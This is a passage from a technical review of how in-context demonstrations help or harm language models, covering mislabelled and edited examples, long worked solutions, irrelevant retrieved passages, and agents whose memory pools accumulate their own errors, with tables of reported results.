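Li and colleagues propose J-ICL (J for jurisdiction), a method that trains models on both situations. It uses groups of prompts that share a question and its right answer. In one group, the task is to count the occurrences of the letter "a" in a sentence, and the right answer is 6. One prompt contains correct counts and an instruction to apply the same rule. A matching prompt contains counts that are all one too high, a note that they illustrate a private proposal that has not replaced ordinary counting, and a request for the ordinary count. The false rule gives 7, but the training target is still 6. The method also pairs prompts that present different false rules, or the same one in different words. The model is trained only on its final answer, with no separate marker for whether the rule applies.

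The next table compares it with two older methods, symbol tuning and MetaICL, which trains a model on many tasks formatted as examples followed by a question. Each cell gives the Reality Rate and then the ICLEval accuracy, in per cent.

| Model | No extra training | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66 / 67.21 | 22.89 / 72.55 | 26.40 / 68.68 | 27.43 / 73.14 |
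| Qwen3-8B | 27.51 / 69.66 | 24.26 / 75.93 | 9.77 / 74.85 | 33.95 / 76.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12 / 72.25 | 22.32 / 74.02 | 8.30 / 77.16 | 36.87 / 78.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.50 / 64.31 | 4.28 / 68.04 | 20.25 / 64.66 | 43.33 / 69.25 |

Both older methods improved general in-context learning but lowered the Reality Rate on every model, sometimes by a large margin. J-ICL improved both scores on three models and left the Reality Rate of Qwen3-4B unchanged. Without the prompts in which the rule does not apply, J-ICL training gave Qwen3-8B a Reality Rate of 17.25%, lower than with no extra training. Even with J-ICL, every model preferred the false-rule answer more than half the time.

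The two abilities also trade off against each other. When Li and colleagues raised the share of training cases in which the rule does not apply from 40% to 60%, Qwen3-4B's Reality Rate rose from 27.43% to 34.71%, but its ICLEval accuracy fell from 73.14% to 62.89%, below where it had started. They chose the settings that best preserved in-context learning, so the gains in the table are not the largest the method can produce.

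A model could score well by learning to reject any rule described with words such as "private". To check, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each question in which the false rule explicitly applied, one calling the rule private and the other calling it official. After J-ICL training, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to both versions 96.77% of the time, so the wording alone did not determine its answers. Matching answers do not by themselves show that it followed the rule, however. When they reworded the original statements in three ways, the trained model still scored 3.21 to 7.20 points higher than the untrained version.

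### Showing wrong examples marked as wrong

Another approach puts wrong answers in the prompt, labelled as wrong. *LC-ICL* (You, Yan and Zhao, 2026) used this approach to extract names and the relations between them from text. A Llama model first did the task on 2,500 training sentences. A second model then compared the first model's output with the correct answers and gave each mistake a label such as "Correct entities, incorrect relation". For each new sentence, the software retrieves the most similar correct example and the most similar labelled mistake.

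You and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missing items. With Llama-3.3-70B, adding the labelled mistake to the correct example raised F1 on all eight datasets, by between 2.3 points on a set of news relations and 18.2 on a set of disease names. Naming the type of error generally worked better than explaining it in a sentence. It scored 12.17 points higher on the same set of news relations, but 2.62 points lower on a set with only one kind of relation. However, each stored mistake comes with its correct answer, so part of the gain may come from having a second solved example in the prompt.

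Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo one correct example and one wrong one, with an instruction to avoid the mistake. Compared with two similar correct examples, this prompt tied on three of seven reasoning datasets and did worse on the other four, by 4.2 points on the arithmetic problems of SVAMP.

The wrong examples helped more when used to choose correct ones. For each query, Liang and colleagues found the most similar problem that the model had got wrong, then retrieved the correctly solved problem closest to it. They left the mistake out of the prompt, so the model could not copy it. With one example chosen this way and one chosen by similarity to the query, accuracy on SVAMP was 83.7%, compared with 81.8% when both were chosen by similarity.

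Both methods need the right answers to find the mistakes. They can help with errors someone has already identified, but not with a pool whose labels are all reversed without anyone noticing.

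## Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A correctly labelled example can still mislead a model about a query with similar wording, so correcting every label in a pool would not make every demonstration useful.

A demonstration is harmful if adding it to a prompt increases the model's errors, which Qiu and colleagues define as negative utility. Few experiments remove one example at a time. Most compare a prompt that has a set of examples with one that has no examples or a different set. The choice of comparison matters because a set can produce lower accuracy than another set but higher accuracy than no examples.

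### Right answers that turn wrong

Overall accuracy can hide harm to individual queries. If examples correct 100 answers out of 1,000 and spoil 70, accuracy rises by only 3 points. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, counted the changes in both directions. They gave four models the queries of nine classification datasets, first with no examples and then with five correctly labelled ones. The table covers queries for which a model gave one of the allowed labels both times, and shows the average percentage whose answers changed. (The paper calls the second model GPT-3.)

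| Model | Right to wrong, random examples | Right to wrong, retrieved | Wrong to right, random examples | Wrong to right, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.37 | 10.09 | 13.13 | 15.66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 7.96 | 8.55 | 10.34 | 13.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.88 | 6.26 | 7.25 | 10.97 |
| Llama-2 13B | 13.40 | 12.16 | 12.47 | 12.47 |

Retrieved examples spoiled slightly fewer answers than random ones for three models and slightly more for the fourth. For most models, retrieval's advantage came mainly from correcting more wrong answers. Results on some datasets were much worse than average. On one hate-speech dataset, random examples spoiled 20% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and corrected 3%.

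The examples did not cause all of these changes. The models' outputs were partly random, so running the same prompt twice would also have changed some answers. Long and colleagues do not report how many. The net gains are more reliable than the separate counts.

Overall accuracy still rose, mostly because examples taught the models which labels to use and how to write them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, random examples added 14.0 points this way and only 0.9 by improving the choice between labels. Most of the benefit disappeared when the instructions listed the allowed labels. A model that already answers in the right form therefore has less to gain from examples, but they can still turn its correct answers into wrong ones.

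Long and colleagues also retrieved the most similar examples from every class except the query's own. All the labels were correct, but the models chose between labels less accurately than with random examples from the same classes. A close neighbour with a correct label can evidently mislead a model much as the mislabelled neighbours did in the copying experiments.

### Changing the examples and keeping them correct

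Qiu and colleagues tested this more directly by editing the text of demonstrations and updating the labels to match. In the film sentences of SST-2, for example, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed its label from positive to negative. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, and they replaced some or all of them with edited ones. They left the test sentences unedited and averaged the results over 100 random selections.

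In the control condition, neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced the demonstrations' sentences. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No examples | None edited | Half edited | Three-quarters edited | All edited | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
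| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With all 32 examples edited, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33 points lower than with the original examples and 32 points lower than with none. The accuracy of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models barely changed. Larger models were not always more robust, as Llama-2-70B fell to 87.6% and Llama-2-13B only to 97.3%. The models answered nearly every test sentence correctly without examples, so the test could hardly have detected any benefit from adding them. Judging by the scores, the test set seems to have had only about 110 sentences.

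The neutral facts did much less damage, so the edited examples did more than disrupt the prompt or obscure the task. One likely reason is that the edited examples fit both the intended task and the rule "give the opposite of what the sentiment words suggest", since a sentence containing "wonderful" is labeled negative. A model that adopts the second rule will mislabel an ordinary review, even though every label in the prompt is correct.

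A second test, in which Qiu and colleagues edited the test sentences too, supports this explanation for most models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.6% with no examples, 85.6% with edited examples and 62.6% with ordinary ones, so ordinary examples did more harm in this test. Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.1% with no examples, 99.2% with edited ones and 37.3% with ordinary ones. The smallest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were exceptions, because edited examples made them worse on edited sentences as well.

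Qiu and colleagues describe the effect as a shift in the evidence that the prompt provides. They suppose that the model gives each example $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The share of the evidence that comes from edited examples is then

$$m = \sum_{i \in \text{edited}} w_i$$

If the weights are equal, $m$ is the fraction of examples that are edited. Removing one edited example with weight $w$ changes $m$ to $(m - w)/(1 - w)$. With 16 of 32 examples edited and equal weights, removing one lowers $m$ from 0.5 to 0.484. If that example had 20% of the weight, $m$ would fall to 0.375. An edited example harms ordinary queries whenever the error rate rises with $m$.

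The formula also shows a weakness in judging examples one at a time. If all 32 are edited, removing any one of them leaves $m$ at 1, so each has a utility of zero, although together they lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 32 points. Qiu and colleagues did not measure the weights, and they present the account as a simplification of what happens inside the model.

The position of the edited examples affected the accuracy of smaller models, but not in a consistent direction. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones were nearest the query and 70.1% when they came first in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher with the edited examples nearest the query (92.8%) than with them first (85.2%). Small differences in this test mean little, because Llama-2-7B scored 88.2% here with 24 randomly placed edited examples but 80.3% under the same conditions in the main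 experiment. Still, no single ordering of retrieved examples looks safe for every model.

A retriever that compares only inputs would not filter out such examples. The eight demonstrations BM25 returned from the edited pool overlapped by 93% on average with the eight it returned from the original pool. Avoiding the harm would require a retriever that selects demonstrations by utility.

The edits had mixed effects on harder tasks. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked arithmetic examples, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem about how many there are. On the more complex problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the two larger Llama-2 models did not lose accuracy. For logic puzzles, the researchers added distracting facts to eight examples and shuffled the premises. On the hardest puzzles, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still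 above the 56.5% it scored with no examples.

### Worked solutions and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, often do worse when the prompt contains worked solutions. One possible cause is that standard examples date from weaker models and show poorer reasoning than the newer models produce themselves. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* by using better examples, drawn from 114,000 solved problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. For each test question, a retriever returned the problems whose embeddings were most similar to the question's.

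One study tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Adding one correct example lowered the accuracy of every model, by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME and 1% to 5% on GPQA. Adding three lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and by 4% to 8% on GPQA. Two of the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to explain the losses.

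Wang and colleagues read failed answers and identified two causes, one of which is copying steps from a problem that is only superficially similar. In their example, the demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, to make the difference between two numbers small. The new question is about multiples of 22 made from the same digits, and the model's solution requires the digits in odd and even positions to each add up to 18.

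This example is weaker than it looks. The eight digits add up to 36, so divisibility by 11 does force both sums to be 18. The copied step leaves out the other requirement, that the last digit must be even.

The other cause is that the model fails to adapt the demonstrated method to the new question. In one case, the demonstration turns a seating rule into a list of forbidden pairs. The new question forbids choosing a chair and both its neighbours, so the model should have listed the forbidden groups of three. Instead it forbade choosing any two neighbouring chairs, which is a much stricter rule. These are individual cases, and Wang and colleagues do not count how often each kind of failure occurred.

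One experiment suggests that a correct example lowers accuracy partly while the model reasons and partly while it writes its final answer. The model first reasoned with the example in its prompt, then wrote its final answer from only the question and that reasoning. It did better than when the example stayed in the prompt throughout, but worse than with no example.

Their fuller remedy, Insight-to-Solve, uses the examples only to produce notes:

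1. The model compares the example question with the new one and lists what they share and how they differ.
2. It uses that comparison to pick out the methods in the example's solution that should carry over.
3. It solves the new question with these notes, without the example's solution in the prompt.

In an extended version, the model then looks for errors in its reasoning and revises it, up to three times. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of both versions and of a vote among 32 answers that the model wrote without examples.

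| Model | Test | No examples | Notes | Notes and revision | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA | 51.3 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GPQA | 59.5 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA | 39.0 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

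Both versions beat the prompt with no examples in every row, so the method removes the harm. It is less clear that the examples themselves add much. Wang and colleagues estimate that the extended version and the vote process the question a similar number of times, and the vote, which uses no examples, did better in four of the six rows. They consider a vote of three answers a fair match for the basic version, which did better than that vote every time, but by 0.1 to 2.7 points.

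The example solutions were also long, averaging about 6,100 tokens for AIME and 3,000 for GPQA, so some of the harm could come from their length rather than their content.

### Long prompts and the wrong problem

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on length. It mainly compares methods in which a model writes its own instructions after reviewing past attempts, but it includes worked examples as a baseline. The examples were the model's own correct solutions to training problems. The next table shows Ministral-3-8B's results on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

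| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Accuracy (%) | Replies that gave an example's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to solve step by step, no examples | | 87.5 | |
| Three random worked examples | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
| Three retrieved worked examples | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |
| One retrieved worked example | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |

The retrieved examples were longer because they came from problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, and these problems tended to need more reasoning. Cutting the examples from three to one brought the prompt down to the length of the random set, and accuracy returned to about the same level. But this also left only one other problem in the prompt for the model to confuse with the question, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of examples.

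With three retrieved examples, 64.3% of replies gave an example's answer. If the other replies had been as accurate as replies to a prompt without examples, overall accuracy would have been 31%. Answering the wrong problem therefore accounts for about 56 of the 61 points lost.

The same kind of prompt helped on other tasks. The next table shows scores with no examples and then with three random worked examples.

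| Task | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiddleMatch: find the name between two others in a list | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| MATH500: competition mathematics | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| IFBench: follow detailed instructions | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| HotpotQA: combine facts from several documents | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
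| AppWorld: carry out tasks in simulated apps | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

Examples raised the score in seven of the 15 cases and lowered it in eight, though several of the changes are too small to mean much. On MATH500 they raised Gemma's accuracy and lowered Ministral's, probably because Gemma often failed to put its final answer in the required box. When another model extracted the answers from Gemma's failed replies, its accuracy without examples rose from 67.7% to about 91%. Gemma therefore made many formatting mistakes that examples could fix, much as in the experiments by Long and colleagues, whereas Ministral already answered 87.5% of the problems correctly.

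### Accurate but irrelevant passages

Retrieved passages can lower accuracy in similar ways, even though they contain no worked answers to copy. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 declined every question when it received off-topic passages. Its prompt told it to reply "Not enough information" if the context did not contain the answer.

The instruction also lowered the model's accuracy when retrieval worked normally. With unaltered retrieved passages, the model was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% with no context. It missed eight questions that it could answer without help, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for, mostly because the search had not found the relevant passage. The test used only 37 different questions. Many were about well-known subjects, so the instruction would probably have lowered accuracy less on facts that the model did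 not already know.

Without such an instruction, irrelevant text can lead a model to wrong answers. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on 11 datasets, adding three kinds of distraction to the questions: a random document, a random chat history, or a document that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

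The look-alike documents were usually the most harmful. On MultihopRAG, where answers depend on several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.0% with a random document and to 33.0% with a look-alike. Resemblance made no clear difference on AIME, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to 81.3% with a random document and 83.2% with a look-alike, and Qwen3-4B fell from 82.7% to 60.0% and 59.3%, respectively. Resemblance probably matters most when the model has to find the right text among several candidates.

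The largest drop that Lee and colleagues report, 80.6% for a small DeepSeek model, is partly due to how they average scores. They use the harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply, and that model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Without that test, the drop would be about 51%.

Rewording the prompt to counter the distraction had little effect in most cases. For Qwen3-4B with look-alike documents, it raised the average only from 24.6 to 25.0. Training the model with rewards for correct answers and for identifying the useful information raised the average to 33.4.

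### Length, resemblance, size and instructions

Zhang and colleagues tested length separately from content. They paraphrased each mathematics problem into a new problem that needed the same method, and used its solution as the example. To prevent copying, they removed pairs with the same final answer. A short example raised accuracy well above that of a prompt with no examples. When they repeated the same example many times, accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below the level without examples. This limit on length is different from the theoretical best number of retrieved examples, which depends on bias and noise, not on the length of the text.

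Demonstrations that resemble the question help when similar questions need the same method. Every MiddleMatch question follows one template, so any solved question shows how to solve the others. The results of Chung and colleagues suggested that similar mathematics problems often need different methods. A misleading example can also do more harm when it looks more like an ordinary one. When Qiu and colleagues rewrote their edited sentences to match the originals less closely, substituting a few of them did less damage.

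Edited examples affected larger models less in most of the model families that Qiu and colleagues tested, but size gave less protection against long worked solutions. The largest model that Wang and colleagues tested, with 32 billion weights, also got worse as they added examples. On SST-2, size may seem to protect more than it does, because the test is easy and the largest models scored close to 100% with or without examples. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

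Instructions can change which kind of error a model makes. A model told to answer only from its context will abstain when the context is irrelevant, while a model without that instruction may use the irrelevant text or ignore it. Instructions can also replace some of what examples provide, as the list of allowed labels did for Long and colleagues. If a model needs examples mainly to learn the answer format, describing the format in the instructions avoids the risk that it will copy an example's steps or answer an example's question.

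## Pools built from the model's own answers

The mistakes described so far came from people or from researchers who corrupted a pool on purpose, but a model can also add its own. Labels are expensive, and worked solutions cost even more, so some teams let a model answer unlabelled questions and use its answers as demonstrations. Agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, also store a record of each attempt and retrieve it when a similar task arrives.

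When a pool is built from the model's own answers, wrong answers can come back as examples, even if no outsider has tampered with the pool. Suppose a film website lets the model label new reviews and adds each one to the pool. The model takes a sarcastic review literally and stores it as positive. When it labels the next sarcastic review, it retrieves the first as an example. Because models tend to copy the label of a close match, it is likely to label the second review positive too, and it may then retrieve both mistakes when it labels a third.

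### Similar questions with the same mistake

When the model wrote the answers in the pool, choosing similar examples can be worse than choosing at random. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of 600 school arithmetic problems. GPT-3 solved 78.7% of them with no examples, 86.2% with eight random examples whose solutions it had written itself, and 82.8% when those eight were the most similar problems instead. With solutions written by people, it solved 91.7%.

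On two other tests, where the examples came with human-written solutions, similar examples beat random ones by 0.4 and 3.5 points. These gaps are small, and the tests differ from MultiArith, so they are weak evidence that GPT-3's own mistakes caused the reversal. Better evidence comes from the 128 problems that GPT-3 got wrong without examples, of which it still failed 46.9% with similar examples, compared with 25.8% with random ones.

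These figures also imply that similar examples turned no more right answers into wrong ones than random examples did. Of the 472 problems that GPT-3 solved unaided, it missed about 43 with similar examples and about 50 with random ones. Similar examples did worse overall only because they corrected fewer of GPT-3's original mistakes.

One problem asks how long a chef needs to cook the remaining potatoes. GPT-3's solutions to the most similar problems wrongly calculated the time for all the potatoes, and GPT-3 repeated the mistake when the prompt included those solutions. It answered correctly when the prompt included random examples instead.

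Mistakes of this kind were concentrated among similar questions. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 problems into eight groups by similarity, GPT-3's error rate was 52.3% in one group, compared with 21.3% overall. If a problem from that group retrieved eight neighbours from the same group, about four of their solutions would be wrong on average, compared with fewer than two under random selection.

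To keep a single weak group from filling the prompt, Auto-CoT takes one question from near the centre of each group, preferring short questions with short solutions. It matched or beat hand-written examples on each of ten reasoning tests, by an average of 1.1 points. Its accuracy did not fall significantly even when half the examples were wrong. But Auto-CoT avoids the harm by giving up retrieval, since it uses the same examples for every query.

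### Keeping only the confident answers

Another remedy is to leave doubtful answers out of the pool. Li and Qiu (2023), in *MoT* (short for Memory-of-Thought), had ChatGPT answer each unlabelled question several times. The software takes the most common answer, along with one of the solutions that led to it, and measures disagreement by the entropy of the answers:

$$u = -\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j$$

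where $p_j$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $j$. If all eight of eight attempts agree, $u$ is 0. If six give one answer and two give another, it is 0.56, and an even split gives 0.69. The pool keeps only questions with a $u$ below a set threshold.

For each query, the system divides the pool into four groups, finds the ten most similar entries in each, and asks ChatGPT which of the ten would help most. The table shows average scores on ten reasoning tests.

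| Examples in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| A few fixed examples | 65.5 |
| Retrieved from the confident answers | 69.2 |
| Retrieved from a pool with all wrong answers removed | 71.3 |

The confidence filter therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain of a perfect filter. Without a filter, retrieval did slightly worse than the fixed examples on some tests. With the filter, choosing entries by similarity helped again. On DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, it scored 64.7, compared with 57.5 for random entries from the pool, but the gain on three other tests was less than one point.

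A confidence filter cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time. If ChatGPT misread the potato question in every attempt, $u$ would be 0 and the wrong solution would stay in the pool.

### Agents that retrieve their own records

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied pools that grow while an agent works. They ran three agents with GPT-4o-mini as the model:

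- One writes code to answer questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks, with four past records retrieved for each).
- One plans the path of a self-driving car (2,000 tasks, one record).
- One identifies attacks on a network of connected devices (1,200 tasks, three records).

All three started with 100 to 180 records. The researchers then varied which new attempts entered the pool and which old ones they deleted. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, followed by the final number of records.

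| Rule for the pool | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 / 100 | 40.53 / 180 | 60.25 / 100 |
| Add every attempt | 13.04 / 2,411 | 32.48 / 2,125 | 60.00 / 1,300 |
| Add attempts that a language model approves | 31.35 / 1,881 | 37.03 / 1,161 | 60.67 / 1,083 |
| Add only attempts that match the right answer | 38.86 / 1,012 | 50.94 / 1,178 | 63.33 / 860 |
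| Same, and delete records rarely retrieved | 39.04 / 302 | 50.94 / 467 | 61.83 / 148 |
| Same, and delete records that led to poor results | 42.65 / 784 | 51.81 / 846 | 67.67 / 755 |
| Same, with both kinds of deletion | 42.88 / 248 | 49.81 / 323 | 63.50 / 82 |

Two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. For the third agent, the first three rows differ by less than the sampling error of about 1.4 points.

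Xiong and colleagues explain the losses by "experience-following". The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. A growing pool contains ever closer matches, so the agent repeats its past behaviour more closely, whether or not that behaviour was right. To check that errors were spreading, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved records with correct routes in place of its own, and performance improved at once. The gap between performance with the correct routes and with the agent's own then widened over time for the pools that stored everything or relied on a language model's approval, and closed for the pool that stored only successes.

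When the language model decided which attempts entered the hospital agent's pool, the agent answered about 750 tasks correctly, but the model approved about 1,780 attempts, so more than half of those must have been wrong. The agent's accuracy was still nearly twice that of the agent with only the original 100 records. The language model may have rejected the most harmful failures, such as code that did not run, and wrong code can still show which tables to look in.

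### How far errors can build up

A simple model illustrates when this feedback matters, though it does not describe any of the agents above. Let *e* be the share of wrong entries in the pool, and suppose a new answer is wrong with probability $a + b\,e$. (These letters are unrelated to the exponents in the theory of Zhu and colleagues.) The error rate is *a* when every stored entry is right and *a* + *b* when every one is wrong, so *b* measures how strongly the language model follows its examples.

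If the system stores every answer, *e* stops changing when new answers are wrong as often as stored ones:

$$e = a + b\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

With *a* = 0.05, the share settles at 0.10 when *b* is 0.5 and at 0.50 when *b* is 0.9. It can take a very long time to get there, because each new answer changes a large pool only slightly. If the pool starts with $m_0$ correct entries and grows to *m*, the share of wrong ones is

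$$\frac{a}{1-b}\left[1 - \left(\frac{m_0}{m}\right)^{1-b}\right]$$

| *b* | *m* = 2,400 | *m* = 100,000 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.097 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.136 | 0.249 | 0.50 |

These figures start from 100 correct entries. When *b* is high, a test with a few thousand tasks would miss most of the damage.

To fit the model to a real system, researchers would have to measure the system's error rate on the same queries with zero, one, two, and more wrong entries in the prompt. Comparing different queries is not enough because hard questions tend to have hard neighbours, so wrong entries and wrong answers would occur together even if the language model ignored its examples. Researchers would also need the share of wrong entries among those the retriever returns, which may differ from the share in the pool.

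Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, fitted a similar model to an agent that turns questions into database queries. The agent graded its own answers and showed the grades alongside retrieved entries, so *e* here is the share of wrong entries among those it had marked as correct. They estimated *a* = 0.32 and *b* = 0.38. The agent approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. If *w* is the error rate $a + b\,e$, the share of wrong answers among newly approved ones is

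$$\frac{0.76\,w}{0.76\,w + 0.90\,(1-w)}$$

which equals *e* at 0.45. The observed share was 0.42, and a calculation without feedback gives 0.28. If the agent had trusted every answer, the share would have settled at 0.32/0.62, or 0.52, so self-grading helped only a little. A grader that approved just 10% of the wrong answers would have brought it down to about 0.05.

The estimate of *b* comes from comparing different questions. It stayed positive within each band of difficulty, but it is probably still too high. The agent was wrong 47.6% of the time without memory, so the 32% error rate with clean examples may partly reflect easier questions. The memory still helped slightly, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 54.0%.

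### When the errors take over

Under the linear formula, the share of wrong entries always ends at the same value, whatever the pool contained at the start. If the model instead follows the majority of its examples, the final share depends on the starting pool. Suppose each query retrieves three entries at random, and the new answer is wrong 5% of the time when most of them are right and 95% of the time when most are wrong. These are the same extremes as in the case of *b* = 0.9, where the share settles at 0.50. Here it moves towards 0.06 if fewer than half of the entries are wrong at the start, and towards 0.94 if more than half are.

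Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found that a store of facts from which the system never deletes anything tended to end up either mostly false or mostly clean. In 220 runs that began with 90% false records, 173 ended with a large false majority and 39 ended mostly clean. Only eight ended in between, compared with about 45 if the outcomes had been evenly spread. Models were more likely to copy a false record when they retrieved more false records and when their prior knowledge of the fact was weaker. When every record was false, they copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best.

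Whether the store ended up mostly true or mostly false was usually settled within the first few steps, so the timing of verified records mattered more than their number. A filter that admitted only consistent records made things worse because new records agreed with the false majority. It left 99.3% of the store false with every model. The experiments mostly retrieved records at random. Ranking them by similarity instead changed the share of runs that ended mostly false by 50 percentage points, so the exact figures do not carry over to ordinary retrieval.

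### Rules drawn from past attempts

Many agents also store rules they infer from their records, such as "sort the list before searching it". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared these kinds of memory using three models on household tasks in a text-based game, online shopping and school science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents succeeded on 40.6% of new tasks with no memory, 53.5% with records of past attempts, 49.0% with stored rules and 49.3% with both.

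The best design, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote temporary guidance for each task when that seemed useful, and then discarded the guidance. Keeping the guidance for later tasks lowered success on the household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a faulty rule can return after someone deletes it, because the agent stores the faulty attempts the rule led to and later infers the same rule from them. In most of six settings, rules inferred from records of attempts guided by a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves. This evidence is suggestive at best, since hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

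In a separate test, a model attempted 30 tasks in simulated apps. It completed 12 with correct rules, 6 with incorrect rules and 7 with no rules, so the main harm from incorrect rules in this small test was losing the benefit of correct ones.

If the agent throws away the source of an error, the error can spread further. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) planted one error in chains of steps where a model repeatedly condensed its own memory. In the longest chains, seven of the eight later steps were wrong, and correcting the original error at the end repaired little. The same chains without the planted error had no wrong steps. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to make the agent cite particular past events for each rule so that someone can check the rule against them.

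### What each filter needs

A filter can act before an entry goes into the pool or after the agent has used it.

| Filter | What it needs | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Several answers to each question | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |
| A language model's verdict | A judge whose mistakes differ from the agent's | Mistakes that both make |
| Automatic checker | Answers that software can test | Wrong answers that pass the test |
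| Later outcome | A reliable sign of success after each use | Entries that were lucky or rarely used |
| Human review | Time and knowledge of the task | Entries that become outdated |

Language models often approve their own wrong answers. In tests by Asadolahi and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers to factual questions, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. Using other models to judge Haiku's answers did not solve the problem, because their errors overlapped with Haiku's. When three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

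A checker that looked up evidence was much better than GPT-5.4 at picking out suspect answers. Before any correction, the correlation between an answer's stored grade and its actual correctness was 0.22. Lowering the grades of the answers GPT-5.4 picked out raised the correlation to 0.32, while lowering the grades of those the checker picked out raised it to 0.81.

For database queries, the checks can take much less computation. Asadolahi and colleagues flagged a stored query if it failed to run, returned nothing, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong, and distrusting them raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%. Such a filter can miss many errors and still help. If distrusting a wrong entry gains *g* and distrusting a right one loses *h*, the filter helps overall whenever the share of flagged entries that are wrong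 exceeds $h/(g+h)$. If *h* is twice *g*, that threshold is two-thirds.

Later outcomes can reveal bad entries that looked fine when the agent stored them. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the system counts the successes and failures that follow the use of each stored lesson, and gradually drops lessons with poor records. But up to five lessons enter the prompt together, so a useless one can get credit for a success that another one produced.

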